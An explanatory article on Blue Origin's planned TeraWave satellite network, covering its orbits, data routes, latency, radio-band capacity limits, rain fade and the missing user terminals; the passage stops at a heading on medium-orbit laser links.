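# TeraWave: Blue Origin's planned satellite network for data centers, businesses and governments

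## What Blue Origin announced in January 2026

TeraWave is a planned network of 5,408 communications satellites for data centers, businesses and governments. Blue Origin, the American rocket company that Jeff Bezos founded, announced it on January 21, 2026, and intends to launch the first satellites in the fourth quarter of 2027. The company's release does not include a price, any customers or a completion date for the network.

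Blue Origin plans two layers of satellites. It would place 5,280 at altitudes of 520 to 540 km in low Earth orbit (LEO), which extends up to about 2,000 km. The other 128 would fly at roughly 8,000 to 24,200 km in medium Earth orbit (MEO), which lies between LEO and geostationary orbit (about 35,800 km), where satellites match Earth's rotation. Lasers would link the satellites to one another.

Customers could each get up to 144 gigabits per second (Gbps, billions of bits per second) by radio from the low satellites. The MEO satellites would provide up to 6 terabits per second (Tbps, trillions of bits per second) by laser. The release uses the word "each" only for the radio speed, so it is unclear how many customers could get 6 Tbps at once. Blue Origin promises symmetrical links, which send data as fast as they receive it. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Origin Unveils Satellite Service to Feed Data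 Center Demand* (2026) gave the top speed as six terabytes per second, which is eight times what the company had promised, because a byte is eight bits.

In the release, Blue Origin gives the number of users as "tens of thousands". A comparison table published with the announcement lists about 100,000, according to the trade magazine Via Satellite and the ground-equipment maker Kratos. These customers could buy ordinary business-grade internet access or a point-to-point link, which carries traffic only between two fixed sites. Blue Origin presents both as a complement to optical fiber, mainly for remote, rural or suburban sites where one cut cable can take the whole site offline because a second fiber route would cost too much or take too long to build.

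On the day of the announcement, Blue Origin also applied for a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of satellite systems. The application, quoted by Via Satellite, called the network a "logical progression" of the company's business. Blue Origin argued that cloud computing, AI workloads and video are increasing traffic between data centers, and that operators often do not build fiber networks for customers who cannot tolerate even a brief outage. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), a public notice of February 27, confirms the filing date. Acceptance for filing means only that the application passed an initial review.

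### The company and the people in charge

When Blue Origin announced TeraWave in January 2026, it had never run a satellite network. It made rocket engines, including the one that powers United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket, and flew two rockets, New Shepard and New Glenn. New Shepard carried passengers on short flights to the edge of space. New Glenn, the large, partly reusable rocket that is to launch TeraWave, had flown twice, and on the second flight, in November 2025, its first stage returned and landed, as TechSpot noted. The company was also developing two lunar landers, a commercial space station, a Mars mission and Blue Ring, a vehicle that moves payloads around in space.

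According to *Another Jeff Bezos company has announced plans to develop a megaconstellation*, people in the industry were already worried that Blue Origin had taken on too much too quickly and that its projects were competing for resources. Nine days after the TeraWave announcement, Blue Origin paused New Shepard for at least two years and moved the freed resources to its lunar program. This reduced the competition for resources but didn't obviously help TeraWave.

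Two former Amazon executives are in charge of TeraWave. Dave Limp, Blue Origin's chief executive, used to head Amazon's devices and services business, where he oversaw the satellite project now called Amazon Leo. Lindo St. Angel leads TeraWave itself, as senior vice president of a new division, Emerging Systems. He had recently joined from Amazon, where he spent 15 years and became vice president of hardware at Lab126, the unit that develops its consumer devices. Via Satellite credits him with work on the Echo speaker, the Kindle reader, the Fire tablet and television devices, and the Astro home robot. That work gave him experience designing electronics for mass production, which a network of thousands of satellites also requires, but none of those products is a spacecraft.

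### How a satellite network carries data

Suppose an office has a user terminal on its roof, an antenna that follows satellites across the sky. The terminal sends data by radio to a satellite in view. In the simplest network, the satellite relays the data straight down to a gateway, a ground station with a fiber connection to the internet, and the reply returns the same way. This works only while one satellite has both the office and a gateway in view, so it fails over an ocean or a country without gateways.

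Laser links between satellites remove that limit. The first satellite passes the data to a neighbor, which passes it on until it reaches a satellite above a suitable gateway. On a point-to-point link, the data can come down at the customer's other site without crossing the public internet.

A low-orbit network needs many satellites because each one covers only a small part of the Earth. From a height *h* above a planet of radius *R*, the share of the surface within the horizon is *h* / 2(*R* + *h*). For the Earth, that is just under 4 percent at 530 km, 28 percent at 8,000 km and about 40 percent at 24,200 km. The usable share is much smaller, because hills and buildings block a satellite near the horizon and its signal has to cross more air. If a terminal needs the satellite to be at least 25 degrees above the horizon, the share drops to about 0.5 percent at 530 km and 12 percent at 8,000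 km. Even if the coverage areas could tile the globe without overlapping, reaching every point would take about 200 satellites at 530 km, but only eight or nine at 8,000 km.

Low satellites also move fast. One at 530 km orbits the Earth in about 95 minutes and is usable from a given rooftop for about four minutes before the terminal has to switch to the next one.

Operators accept all this because low satellites are close. A signal takes about 3.5 thousandths of a second to travel up to 530 km and back down, compared with about a quarter of a second by geostationary satellite. With the same equipment, a radio signal from 530 km also arrives more than 200 times stronger than one from 8,000 km.

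The 5,280 low-orbit satellites are mainly for capacity, since coverage alone would require fewer. Each satellite can use the same radio frequencies over a different patch of ground, so each added satellite lets the network carry more traffic at once.

Radio and laser light are both electromagnetic waves that differ here mainly in frequency. TeraWave's radio links to customers would use the Q/V-band, roughly 33 to 75 gigahertz, which is higher than most satellite broadband uses today. The infrared light in a typical communications laser has a frequency thousands of times higher, so it can carry far more data. A laser beam also spreads much less, so more of its power reaches the receiver, but both ends must point at each other very precisely. Rain weakens radio signals at these frequencies, and thick cloud blocks lasers completely. Starlink already uses lasers between satellites, where there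 is no weather. Sending 6 Tbps down through the atmosphere to a customer is much harder.

### Starlink and Amazon Leo

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is by far the largest network of this kind. At the end of September 2026 it had 11,100 satellites in orbit, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*, and 13.6 million consumer subscribers. Semafor's *Blue Origin to launch satellite network to rival Starlink* (2026) gave the number of satellites as 9,400 when TeraWave was announced. Starlink's September figures amount to more than 1,200 subscribers per satellite, while TeraWave at its planned size would have fewer than 20 customers per satellite. The two companies would still compete for large customers, because SpaceX is planning a third generation of Starlink satellites with terabit-level downlinks,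 as the technology news site GeekWire pointed out.

Amazon Leo, known until November 2025 as Project Kuiper, is Amazon's satellite broadband network, with a first generation of more than 3,200 satellites planned. It passed 400 in orbit on November 24, 2026 (Jewett, 2026, *Arianespace Mission Takes Amazon Leo to More than 400 Satellites*), but had not yet begun service, which Amazon had once expected to start in 2025. The Straits Times' *Amazon launches satellites for network to rival Elon Musk’s Starlink* (2026) attributes the delay to trouble getting satellites into orbit. Nine days earlier, a Vulcan rocket had failed with 40 of them aboard. On December 3, Neenan (2026) reported in *Amazon Locks in 120 More Launches with Blue Origin* that Amazon still expects to offer service by the end of 2026.

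Bezos founded both Amazon and Blue Origin, separate companies that now both want to sell satellite links to businesses and governments. Blue Origin told Via Satellite that TeraWave "is its own project" and answers a need its customers had expressed. But Tim Farrar, a satellite communications consultant, suggested to GeekWire that Bezos might be pressing Amazon's management to keep investing in space or to hand Leo over to Blue Origin. He also suggested that Blue Origin wanted a second source of work for its rockets in case Amazon cut back.

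On December 3, 2026, Amazon (2026) announced an order for 120 more New Glenn launches, on top of the 24 already under contract, to expand Leo to more than 7,000 satellites. If Blue Origin planned TeraWave in case Amazon pulled back, it has less need of the network now. The order would also be consistent with the idea that Bezos was applying pressure, but no evidence links the order to TeraWave.

### The promised speeds beside familiar ones

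Amazon Leo is a useful comparison because Amazon has stated download and upload speeds for both households and large organizations. ISPreview (2026), a British broadband news site, lists home speeds of 400 megabits (millions of bits) per second for downloads and 100 for uploads. The largest terminal, for businesses and governments, is meant to reach 1 Gbps for downloads and 400 megabits per second for uploads. The last column of the table shows how long a customer would need to send one terabyte, about what a laptop's drive holds, at the full promised speed.

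| Connection | Download | Upload | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Leo, home | 0.4 Gbps | 0.1 Gbps | 22 hours |
| Amazon Leo, largest business terminal | 1 Gbps | 0.4 Gbps | 5.6 hours |
| TeraWave, radio from LEO | 144 Gbps | 144 Gbps | 56 seconds |
| TeraWave, laser from MEO | 6,000 Gbps | 6,000 Gbps | 1.3 seconds |

GeekWire called TeraWave's top speed 6,000 times that of Amazon Leo, which is right for downloads. For uploads the ratio is 15,000, because Leo's business terminal sends data less than half as fast as it receives it. Upload speed matters little to a household that mostly watches and reads, but much more to a company that copies its records to a distant data center every night. The companies have only promised the speeds in the table. Amazon Leo has not yet started paid service, and TeraWave's figures are planned maximums.

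### Two questions about the plan

The announcement met with doubt that anyone could build such a network on time. One skeptic, in ISS Tracker's *Blue Origins surprise TeraWave constellation jolts LEO broadband race*, said that there were not even enough rockets to launch Amazon Leo on schedule. A Blue Origin spokesperson replied that the company would use its own New Glenn fleet, but did not elaborate. Owning the rocket helps because Blue Origin can decide whose satellites fly first and need not pay another company's prices. But New Glenn had flown only twice by then, and Amazon has now contracted for 144 launches on it. The newest 120 of those launches begin in 2029, when Blue Origin would still have most of its own satellites to launch unless it moves very quickly.

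In its release, Blue Origin described data centers as customers on the ground and did not mention computing in space. In the passages of its FCC application that Via Satellite quotes, the company compared the network with fiber on land and under the sea. Some observers in January still took TeraWave for groundwork for orbital data centers, which are satellites that carry computer chips and run computing jobs on solar power. A network of laser-linked satellites with terabit connections to Earth could carry data for computers in orbit as well as on the ground. In March 2026 Blue Origin applied to the FCC for Project Sunrise, a system of up to 51,600 computing satellites.

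## The orbits and the route that data takes

Blue Origin's FCC application divides the 5,280 low-orbit satellites among three shells and the 128 MEO satellites among five, according to SpaceNews' *Blue Origin plans bespoke high-speed Starlink rival*. *Starlink Constellation* (2026) defines a shell as a set of satellites that share one altitude and one inclination, the tilt of an orbit relative to the equator. The satellites in a shell follow one another around several rings, called orbital planes, which cross the equator at different longitudes.

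TeraWave's low shells would hold 1,760 satellites each on average, and its MEO shells only about 26. For comparison, one of Starlink's shells has 1,584 satellites at about 550 km, in 72 planes of 22, according to *In-Orbit Optical SSA Using Proliferated LEO Satellites for Space Traffic Monitoring* (2026). Neighbors in the same Starlink plane are therefore about 2,000 km apart. The TeraWave application's design table, which Space Intel Report (2026) reproduced, lists the inclinations and the number of planes.

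An orbit's inclination determines which latitudes a satellite can serve, because a satellite in an orbit tilted at 53 degrees never passes over a point more than 53 degrees from the equator. Iridium's 66 satellites cover the whole globe from six orbital planes tilted at 86.4 degrees, at an altitude of about 780 km. Globalstar has 24 satellites in orbits tilted at 52 degrees, and *On the LEO Satellite Constellation Design for North Atlantic Coverage* (2026) rates it as less suitable for continuous coverage.

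Blue Origin promises service anywhere on Earth. If a terminal needs the satellite at least 25 degrees above the horizon, a low satellite can serve the North Pole only from an orbit tilted at least 82 degrees to the equator. Satellites in the MEO layer need much less tilt, at least 49 degrees at 8,000 km and 36 degrees at 24,200 km.

Europe's planned IRIS² network would also have two layers, with about 290 satellites, some at around 1,200 km and others as high as 8,000 km, where TeraWave's MEO layer would begin. Radiation is a problem at these heights because the Earth's magnetic field traps charged particles that damage electronics. Carmel Ortiz of SES, a Luxembourg company that already sells broadband from MEO, called it "a tough orbit, from a radiation standpoint" in a SpaceNews article that ISS Tracker reprinted.

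### Three routes for a message

On the simplest route, a factory far from the nearest fiber line sends a radio message to a single low-orbit satellite, which relays it straight down to a gateway. The satellite uses a different band, the E-band, for the downlink, according to Via Satellite. The factory and the gateway can be at most about 1,800 km apart on this route.

Without lasers, the satellites would therefore need many gateways. Blue Origin is already building ground stations called Quartz to support its space missions, with nine sites due by the end of 2026 (Boyle, 2026, *Blue Origin unveils its Quartz network of ground stations*). With nine gateways, low satellites would be within reach of at least one over less than 5 percent of the Earth's surface.

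The second route goes through both layers. The factory's terminal again sends the message by radio to a low satellite, but this time the satellite passes it up by laser to a MEO satellite. The MEO satellite sends it down, also by laser, to an optical ground station, which is a telescope with a fiber connection. One long link upward can replace a chain of short ones between low satellites. The MEO satellite also has a much larger area in view, so the operator has a better chance of finding a ground station without cloud above it. The factory still gets no more than 144 Gbps, because its own link uses radio.

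The published figures closely fit this use of the MEO layer. There would be about 41 low satellites for each MEO satellite. If each low satellite can handle 144 Gbps, 41 of them can collect 5.9 Tbps, close to the 6 Tbps that Blue Origin gives as the capacity of one MEO satellite. This calculation treats 144 Gbps as the limit of a satellite, as does *TerraWave enters the scene with lasers and game-changing data speeds* (Caton and Bergin, 2026). Blue Origin's release, however, offers that speed to each customer, so a satellite might handle several times as much. The match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if Blue Origin had sized the MEO layer to carry everything the low layer can collect.

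The third route bypasses the low satellites. A data center with its own optical terminal sends a laser beam up to a MEO satellite, which relays the data down to an optical terminal at another data center. Stephanie Plucinsky, a Blue Origin spokesperson, told SpaceNews that 6 Tbps "is the capacity of one MEO satellite" and that the satellite can devote all of it to one such pair. With 128 MEO satellites, at most 128 pairs of sites worldwide could have 6 Tbps at once, and a satellite that gave one pair its full capacity would have none left for traffic from the low satellites.

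### How far apart two ground stations can be

Two stations can use the same satellite only if it is high enough in the sky at both. Take a satellite at height *h* above a planet of radius *R*, and let *e* be the lowest angle above the horizon at which a station can use it. The station can then be at most this far from the point directly below the satellite, as an angle measured at the Earth's center:

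*a* = arccos( *R* cos *e* / (*R* + *h*) ) − *e*

The two stations are farthest apart when they lie on opposite sides of that point, separated by an angle of 2*a*. For a satellite at 8,000 km that is on the horizon at both stations, 2*a* is 127 degrees, or 14,200 km along the ground. A laser link would not work in that position because the beam would have to cross hundreds of kilometers of air. If the satellite must be at least 25 degrees above the horizon, the distance falls to 9,200 km. The table uses that limit and counts only the time the signal spends traveling.

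| Satellite height | Time for one orbit | Greatest distance between stations | One-way delay, satellite overhead | One-way delay at greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 km | 1.6 hours | 1,800 km | 3.5 ms | 7 ms |
| 8,000 km | 4.8 hours | 9,200 km | 53 ms | 70 ms |
| 24,200 km | 14.8 hours | 12,000 km | 161 ms | 182 ms |

A single satellite in any of the MEO shells could link New York and London, which are about 5,600 km apart. New York and Tokyo are almost 11,000 km apart, so linking them would take a satellite higher than about 14,300 km. London and Sydney, about 17,000 km apart, are too far from each other for any single TeraWave satellite to link.

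Two stations at the greatest possible distance could share a satellite only for the moment when it is exactly halfway between them. Stations well within range could share one for longer, but both terminals would still have to keep switching to new satellites. For New York and London, a satellite at 8,000 km that passed over the midpoint would be usable at both ends for 26 minutes if it flew along the line between the cities, and for 54 minutes if it crossed that line at a right angle. Both figures ignore the Earth's rotation, which changes them somewhat.

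A site should usually have more than one MEO satellite in view. If all 128 flew at 8,000 km, an average of about 16 would be at least 25 degrees above the horizon across sites worldwide. At 24,200 km, the average would be about 26. The number at a particular site would depend on its latitude and the inclinations of the orbital shells. Fewer satellites would be usable at both ends of a link. If all of them were at 8,000 km and spread evenly over the globe, four or five would be usable from both New York and London at any time.

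### Is the MEO layer a "bent pipe"?

Engineers call a satellite a bent pipe if it simply sends back down whatever comes up. A satellite engineer who spoke anonymously to SpaceNews described TeraWave's whole MEO layer this way: "what goes up, comes down to the LEO shell." In the engineer's reading, a MEO satellite could relay data from one LEO satellite to another but not to the next MEO satellite, so the network would lack what the engineer called true global paths in space.

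The claim that traffic comes down to the low layer does not fit the company's account. SpaceNews described the filing as linking the MEO satellites to optical terminals on the ground, and Plucinsky's description of a single satellite joining two ground terminals leaves out the low layer. The engineer also hedged with "as far as we can tell".

It is less clear whether MEO satellites would pass data directly to one another. In its release, Blue Origin calls all 5,408 satellites "optically interconnected", but that would also be true if each MEO satellite had lasers only for low satellites and the ground. Data could still get from any satellite to any other, passing between MEO satellites through a low one. Caton and Bergin write that the MEO satellites will use lasers for links between satellites and describe a mesh that can route data around the world, but they don't specify a direct link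 between two MEO satellites. The FCC's public notice lists only radio frequencies, so it doesn't resolve the question.

The answer would make no difference to many customers, because a single MEO satellite can connect New York to London, or a data center in Virginia to one in Oregon. Nor would it affect the promise of 6 Tbps "anywhere on Earth", if that means a site anywhere can reach a MEO satellite, rather than that any two sites can have 6 Tbps between them.

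A lack of direct links between MEO satellites would affect data sent between London and Sydney. With direct links, the data could go up to one MEO satellite, across to another and down, taking about 130 milliseconds through the 8,000 km shell. Without them, the data would have to pass through at least one low satellite or ground station on the way. A low satellite would need 6 Tbps laser links to maintain the full speed, about 40 times what it needs for a customer at 144 Gbps. A stop on the ground would need another optical station with clear sky above it. So if the engineer is right about the missing links, TeraWave could still carry data around the world, but probably not at its top speed between the most distant sites.

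### What the delay rules out

The trade site SatNews wrote that TeraWave's combination of orbits would minimize latency, the delay between sending data and receiving it. That can be true only of the low layer. A signal sent straight up to a satellite at 8,000 km and back down travels 16,000 km, which takes at least 53 milliseconds at the speed of light. Through a satellite at 24,200 km, the trip takes at least 161 milliseconds. Relaying the signal through a low satellite adds almost no delay if that satellite lies along the path, because the total distance is still 16,000 km (530 km up to the low satellite, 7,470 km on to the MEO satellite and 8,000 km down).

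Fiber is faster over most distances, even though light travels through glass at only about two thirds of its speed in space. A direct fiber of 5,600 km, roughly the distance from New York to London, has a one-way delay of about 28 milliseconds. The delay through a MEO satellite halfway between the cities would be about 60 milliseconds at an altitude of 8,000 km and 166 milliseconds at 24,200 km. A chain of laser links between low satellites could in principle beat the fiber, at about 24 milliseconds. In practice, neither cables nor satellite chains run straight, and switching equipment adds delay to both.

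Many applications would work well with a delay of 60 milliseconds. Telephone engineers generally try to keep the one-way delay of a call below 150 milliseconds, so calls would work well through the lowest MEO shell, but their quality would start to decline through the highest. Video streaming and file downloads would work through either, since a player or computer can store data before it is needed.

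Two data centers that keep identical copies of a database are more sensitive to delay. If the first has to wait for the second to confirm each change, every change takes a full round trip, which is 56 milliseconds by the direct fiber, 120 through a satellite at 8,000 km and more than 330 through one at 24,200 km. A bank that processes payments this way would notice the delay. Traders who compete over thousandths of a second could not use the MEO layer, and computers in different cities training one AI model together would lose time whenever they waited for each other's results.

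SatNews describes the MEO layer as handling data replication and transfers between clouds. At 6 Tbps, copying a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) would take about 22 minutes, so an extra tenth of a second of delay at the start doesn't matter. The sender does need a lot of memory, because it has to keep each piece of data until the receiver confirms that it arrived. With a round trip of 120 milliseconds, about 90 gigabytes would be unconfirmed at any moment. Through the highest shell, it would be about 250 gigabytes.

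Dave Limp, Blue Origin's chief executive, said in January that TeraWave would serve both "real-time operations and massive data movement". The low satellites would suit the first use, such as controlling machinery from a distance, because they add only a few milliseconds of delay per hop, though they offer at most 144 Gbps. The MEO satellites would suit the second, such as moving archives between continents, where waiting a fraction of a second for the first byte matters little.

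## The radio links from low orbit

Blue Origin asked the FCC for frequencies in four parts of the radio spectrum. The FCC's public notice lists the ranges, and Via Satellite and Space Intel Report describe how Blue Origin proposes to use them.

| Band | Satellite to Earth | Earth to satellite | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q/V-band | 37.5–42.0 GHz | 47.2–50.2 and 50.4–51.4 GHz | Customers |
| E-band | 71–76 GHz | 81–86 GHz | Gateways |
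| Ka-band | 18.8–19.3 GHz | 28.6–29.1 GHz | Control |
| S-band | 2.200–2.290 GHz | 2.025–2.110 GHz | Control |

Satellites use the control links to report their condition and position and to receive commands. These links carry little data but have to work in bad weather, so the lower frequencies suit them. In its application for Project Sunrise, Blue Origin (2026) asks for the same two Ka-band ranges for the same purpose.

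### Why higher bands carry more data

A radio link's capacity depends on its bandwidth, the width of the block of frequencies it occupies. Higher-frequency bands have more room for wide blocks. TeraWave's Q/V-band downlink would be 4.5 GHz wide, more than twice the width of the entire S-band, which runs from 2 to 4 GHz and is already crowded with phones, radars and Wi-Fi.

Beams are also narrower at higher frequencies. A satellite antenna that covers a certain area at 12 GHz covers about one eleventh of that area at 40 GHz. The satellite can therefore point more beams at different places and use the same frequencies in each. At 40 GHz, an antenna half a meter wide at an altitude of 530 km would produce a beam covering a spot about 10 km across.

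In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data without errors:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* the bandwidth in hertz, *S* the power of the received signal and *N* the power of the noise. Doubling the bandwidth doubles the capacity if *S*/*N* stays the same. Doubling the power of a signal that is already strong adds only about one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth.

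### What 144 Gbps demands

An operator can use every frequency twice, because radio waves come in two polarizations (rotating clockwise and counterclockwise, for example) that an antenna can tell apart. The table shows 144 Gbps divided by the bandwidth in the filing, and how clear the signal would have to be according to Shannon's formula.

| Link | Bits per second per hertz, in each polarization | Signal power relative to noise |
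|---|---|---|
| Downlink, one polarization | 32 | 4.3 billion |
| Downlink, both polarizations | 16 | 65,535 |
| Uplink, one polarization | 36 | 69 billion |
| Uplink, both polarizations | 18 | 262,143 |

Even with both polarizations, a receiver would have to distinguish at least 65,536 versions of the wave on the downlink. The latest Wi-Fi uses 4,096, usually within a single building. DVB-S2X, a common standard for satellite links, reaches just under 6 bits per second per hertz. At 6 bits per second per hertz, a beam using the whole Q/V-band allotment in both polarizations would carry 54 Gbps down and 48 Gbps up, about a third of what Blue Origin promises.

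Closing the gap with power alone, by raising an uplink from 48 to 144 Gbps in the same bandwidth, would take more than 4,000 times the power. For example, the terminal and the satellite might each have a half-meter dish with 60 percent efficiency, with the satellite 45 degrees above the horizon and its receiver at a noise temperature of 500 kelvin. In clear air, 48 Gbps would then need at least 2.4 watts of radio power in each polarization, and 144 Gbps about 10,000 watts.

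A single beam therefore could not realistically carry 144 Gbps, but three satellites at once could. Each could use the full set of frequencies if they were far enough apart in the sky for the terminal to separate their signals. A terminal that can use satellites down to 25 degrees above the horizon would have about 27 TeraWave satellites in view, on average across sites worldwide. The customer would need three antennas, or one that can form three beams.

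Current services are far slower. SES's O3b mPOWER satellites in MEO offer no more than 10 Gbps per link, as Jean-Baptiste Thépaut of the consultancy Novaspace told Via Satellite (2026). In the same article, Caleb Henry of the research firm Quilty Space said symmetrical speeds "won't be easy to pull off". For TeraWave, the upload is harder than the download because it has less bandwidth and the customer's terminal has to supply the power.

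### A limit for each customer or each satellite

The 144 Gbps figure is better read as the limit for each customer, as in Blue Origin's release, than as the limit for each satellite, as Caton and Bergin have it. The frequencies in the filing don't limit a satellite to 144 Gbps, because it can reuse them in every beam. Dave Limp also described the figure as a speed for each customer in a statement that SpaceNews quoted. However, the company has not published a satellite's total capacity.

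But customers could not all have the full speed at once. If the about 19 customers per low satellite all used 144 Gbps, each satellite would carry 2.7 Tbps on average, and more over populated land, since satellites spend much of their time over oceans. A gateway link has 5 GHz of E-band in each direction, enough for about 60 Gbps using both polarizations at 6 bits per second per hertz. Bringing down one customer's 144 Gbps would therefore take three gateway links, unless the traffic went up to the MEO layer by laser.

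In the article that ISS Tracker reprinted, Blue Origin's Stephanie Plucinsky said that "each customer receives reserved speeds". That is compatible with the arithmetic if most customers reserve far less than the maximum. The "multigigabit user connections" also mentioned in the release may be closer to what a typical site would buy.

### How rain weakens the signal

Most raindrops are 1 to 5 millimeters across. A 12 GHz wave, typical of home satellite television, is 25 millimeters long and passes through most rain with little loss. At 40 GHz the wavelength is 7.5 millimeters, much closer to the size of a raindrop, so rain absorbs and scatters far more of the signal. Rain also gives off faint radio noise, which makes the weakened downlink signal harder to detect.

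Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB divides the power by ten, so 20 dB leaves one hundredth of the signal and 30 dB one thousandth. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use, publishes the standard method for predicting the loss. The ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) gives the loss per kilometer as

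*γ* = *k R*<sup>*α*</sup>

where *R* is the rain rate in millimeters per hour, and *k* and *α* depend on the frequency and polarization. In heavy rain of 25 millimeters per hour, this comes to about 1 dB per kilometer at 12 GHz, 2.5 dB at 20 GHz, 7 dB at 40 GHz and 8.5 dB at 50 GHz. At 80 GHz, in the range the gateways would use, it is 11 dB.

The next step is to estimate how much rain the beam crosses, using the procedure in *Estimation of Rain Attenuation of Earth-to-Satellite Link over Nepal* (2021). The engineer takes the height at which rain forms, calculates the length of the slanted path below it, and applies a correction because an intense storm rarely fills the whole path. The calculation starts from the rain rate exceeded at a site for 0.01 percent of the year, or 53 minutes. Another formula converts the result to other percentages of the year.

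Each entry in the table is the loss a link must tolerate to reach the stated availability, which is the share of time it works at its promised speed. The losses are calculated with the ITU method for two illustrative sites at sea level, with the satellite 45 degrees above the horizon. At the dry site, rain exceeds 20 millimeters per hour for 53 minutes a year and forms at heights of up to 4 km. At the wet site, rain exceeds 100 millimeters per hour for the same amount of time and forms at heights of up to 5 km.

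| Availability | Time below promised speed per year | Dry site, 40 GHz down | Dry site, 50 GHz up | Wet site, 40 GHz down | Wet site, 50 GHz up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88 hours | 4 dB | 5 dB | 14 dB | 18 dB |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 14 dB | 19 dB | 50 dB | 65 dB |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 37 dB | 49 dB | 107 dB | 135 dB |

Published estimates for Bangladesh are slightly worse than those for the wet site. *Estimation of Rain Attenuation at EHF bands for Earth-to-Satellite Links in Bangladesh* (2017) puts the margin needed for 99.99 percent availability at 109 to 124 dB in Q-band and 138 to 156 dB in V-band, depending on the city. A loss of 109 dB leaves about one 80-billionth of the signal's power.

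Like rain, oxygen weakens radio signals. It absorbs them strongly around 60 GHz, and *On the LEO Satellite Constellation Design for North Atlantic Coverage* shows this absorption already rising sharply at 50 GHz. TeraWave's uplink is around that frequency, so the customer's terminal would have to overcome more loss from both oxygen and rain.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to give the terminal spare power. To keep the 48 Gbps uplink from the earlier example at full speed for 99.9 percent of the year at the dry site, the terminal would need 19 dB in reserve. That is about 80 times the power, or 190 watts in each polarization instead of 2.4. The same reliability at the wet site would take several megawatts. A larger dish would reduce the power needed, but it would cost more and have to point more precisely.

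A link can also slow down when it rains. The transmitter switches to a code that packs fewer bits into each hertz, which the receiver can decode from a weaker signal. By Shannon's formula, a 19 dB loss would cut the 48 Gbps uplink to about 7 Gbps. Slowing down needs little extra equipment and keeps the customer connected, but it doesn't help a customer who has paid for a guaranteed 48 Gbps. It also fails in the worst storms. At a loss of 65 dB, the theoretical capacity is only about 0.2 Mbps, and an ordinary modem would lose the signal at a much smaller loss.

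The network can avoid rain at one gateway by switching to another. *Reading the Sky to Forecast the Ground* (2026), which models the links of SpaceX's Starlink, notes that a beam leaves the rain layer within a few kilometers horizontally. A storm over one gateway will therefore often miss another tens of kilometers away, and with laser links between satellites the replacement can be much farther off. Blue Origin would have to pay for spare gateways and the fiber to reach them. It would need to be able to switch because rain weakens the gateways' E-band links more than the customers' links.

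A customer's terminal can avoid a storm off to one side by switching to a satellite in another part of the sky. When rain is falling on the terminal, every path crosses it, and satellites lower in the sky are worse because their signals pass through more rain. Through a rain layer 5 km deep, the path is 7 km long at 45 degrees above the horizon and 12 km at 25 degrees. Switching also requires other satellites to keep some capacity free, and a customer already using three satellites at once would have fewer alternatives.

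The Bangladesh study suggests designing satellites to use a lower band in the monsoon and the Q/V-band in the dry season. TeraWave's Ka-band allotment, which Blue Origin intends for control, would be too small to take over the customer links' traffic. It is only 0.5 GHz wide in each direction, enough for about 6 Gbps per beam.

Rain also makes radio a less reliable backup for TeraWave's lasers, which clouds can block. Caton and Bergin call the radio links "weather-penetrating". These links would get through ordinary cloud, but a severe storm could block both radio and laser. Thépaut told Via Satellite that Blue Origin would have to deal convincingly with rain fade before Q/V-band could be a credible backup, and that the remedies did not yet appear mature or well proven.

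### What Q/V-band links have done in orbit

Much of the published evidence comes from Alphasat, a geostationary satellite launched in 2013 with an experimental Q/V-band payload. *Satellite Communication and Propagation Experiments*, by Rossi, De Sanctis and colleagues, describes its use for both sending data and measuring the atmosphere. Alphasat transmits steady signals in the Ka- and Q-bands so ground stations can record how much weather weakens them. NASA installed receivers in Milan in 2014, Edinburgh in 2016 and Madrid in 2017.

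*Multiyear Second Order Statistics of ALPHASAT Beacon Measurements at ASI Ground Stations* studies how often fades occur, how long they last and how quickly the signal changes, using Italian records from 2015 to 2023. A network needs this data to determine when to slow a link and how soon to switch to another gateway.

The experiments show that Q/V-band communication through the atmosphere is possible, but they don't test the main difficulties of TeraWave's design. Alphasat stays in nearly the same part of the sky. A TeraWave terminal would have to follow a satellite for about four minutes, while the signal's path through the rain kept changing, and then switch to the next. Blue Origin would also need to make this work at up to 100,000 sites, at much higher data speeds.

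### The missing terminals

Manik Vinnakota, a vice president at Telesat, which is building a rival network called Lightspeed, told SpaceNews that "the user terminal ecosystem for these bands does not exist today." He also expected the terminals to need a lot of power. Independent analysts had raised similar concerns in Via Satellite. Henry expected that it would take a lot of engineering to give customers usable equipment, and Daniel Welch of Valour Consultancy asked how quickly suppliers could produce enough terminals.

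At least one company, ThinKom Solutions, had announced a suitable antenna years earlier. In July 2021, SatNews (2021) reported that ThinKom had developed a terminal for 37.5 to 42.5 GHz and 47.2 to 51.4 GHz, which covers all the Q/V-band frequencies that TeraWave would use. The terminal is 75 cm square, weighs less than 23 kg and draws less than 100 watts. One version can follow two satellites at once and combine their capacity. ThinKom had already tested similar Q-band antennas with a satellite.

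This weakens Vinnakota's claim if he meant that nobody had developed such a terminal. But he spoke of an ecosystem, which implies several suppliers and volume production, not one announced product. ThinKom also gave no data rate. At 48 Gbps per satellite, two beams would provide 96 Gbps of upload, still short of 144 Gbps. A 100-watt terminal could supply the few watts of radio power needed for this in clear air, but not the 190 watts per polarization needed to maintain the link through rain at the dry site. Vinnakota's point about power therefore holds for customers who want both high speed and high availability.

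Other networks could help create a market for terminals. The FCC's *Space Bureau Opens Processing Rounds* (2026) records that SpaceX, Amazon Leo and a startup called Logos Space Services received permission in January and February 2026 to use V-band frequencies. If they build customer equipment for these bands, the parts should become cheaper, although SpaceX and Amazon design their own terminals and might not sell them to a competitor.

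Blue Origin does not appear to have answered Vinnakota directly or announced a TeraWave terminal since. In its January application, quoted by SpaceNews, it said its engineers had the expertise to develop "state-of-the-art satellites and ground terminals". The company has started to install its Quartz ground stations, but these have 3.7-meter antennas for the S- and X-bands, according to Telecompaper's *Blue Origin begins global rollout of Quartz ground station network*. They might be able to help control TeraWave satellites in S-band but would need new equipment to carry customers' data.

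## The laser links from medium orbit

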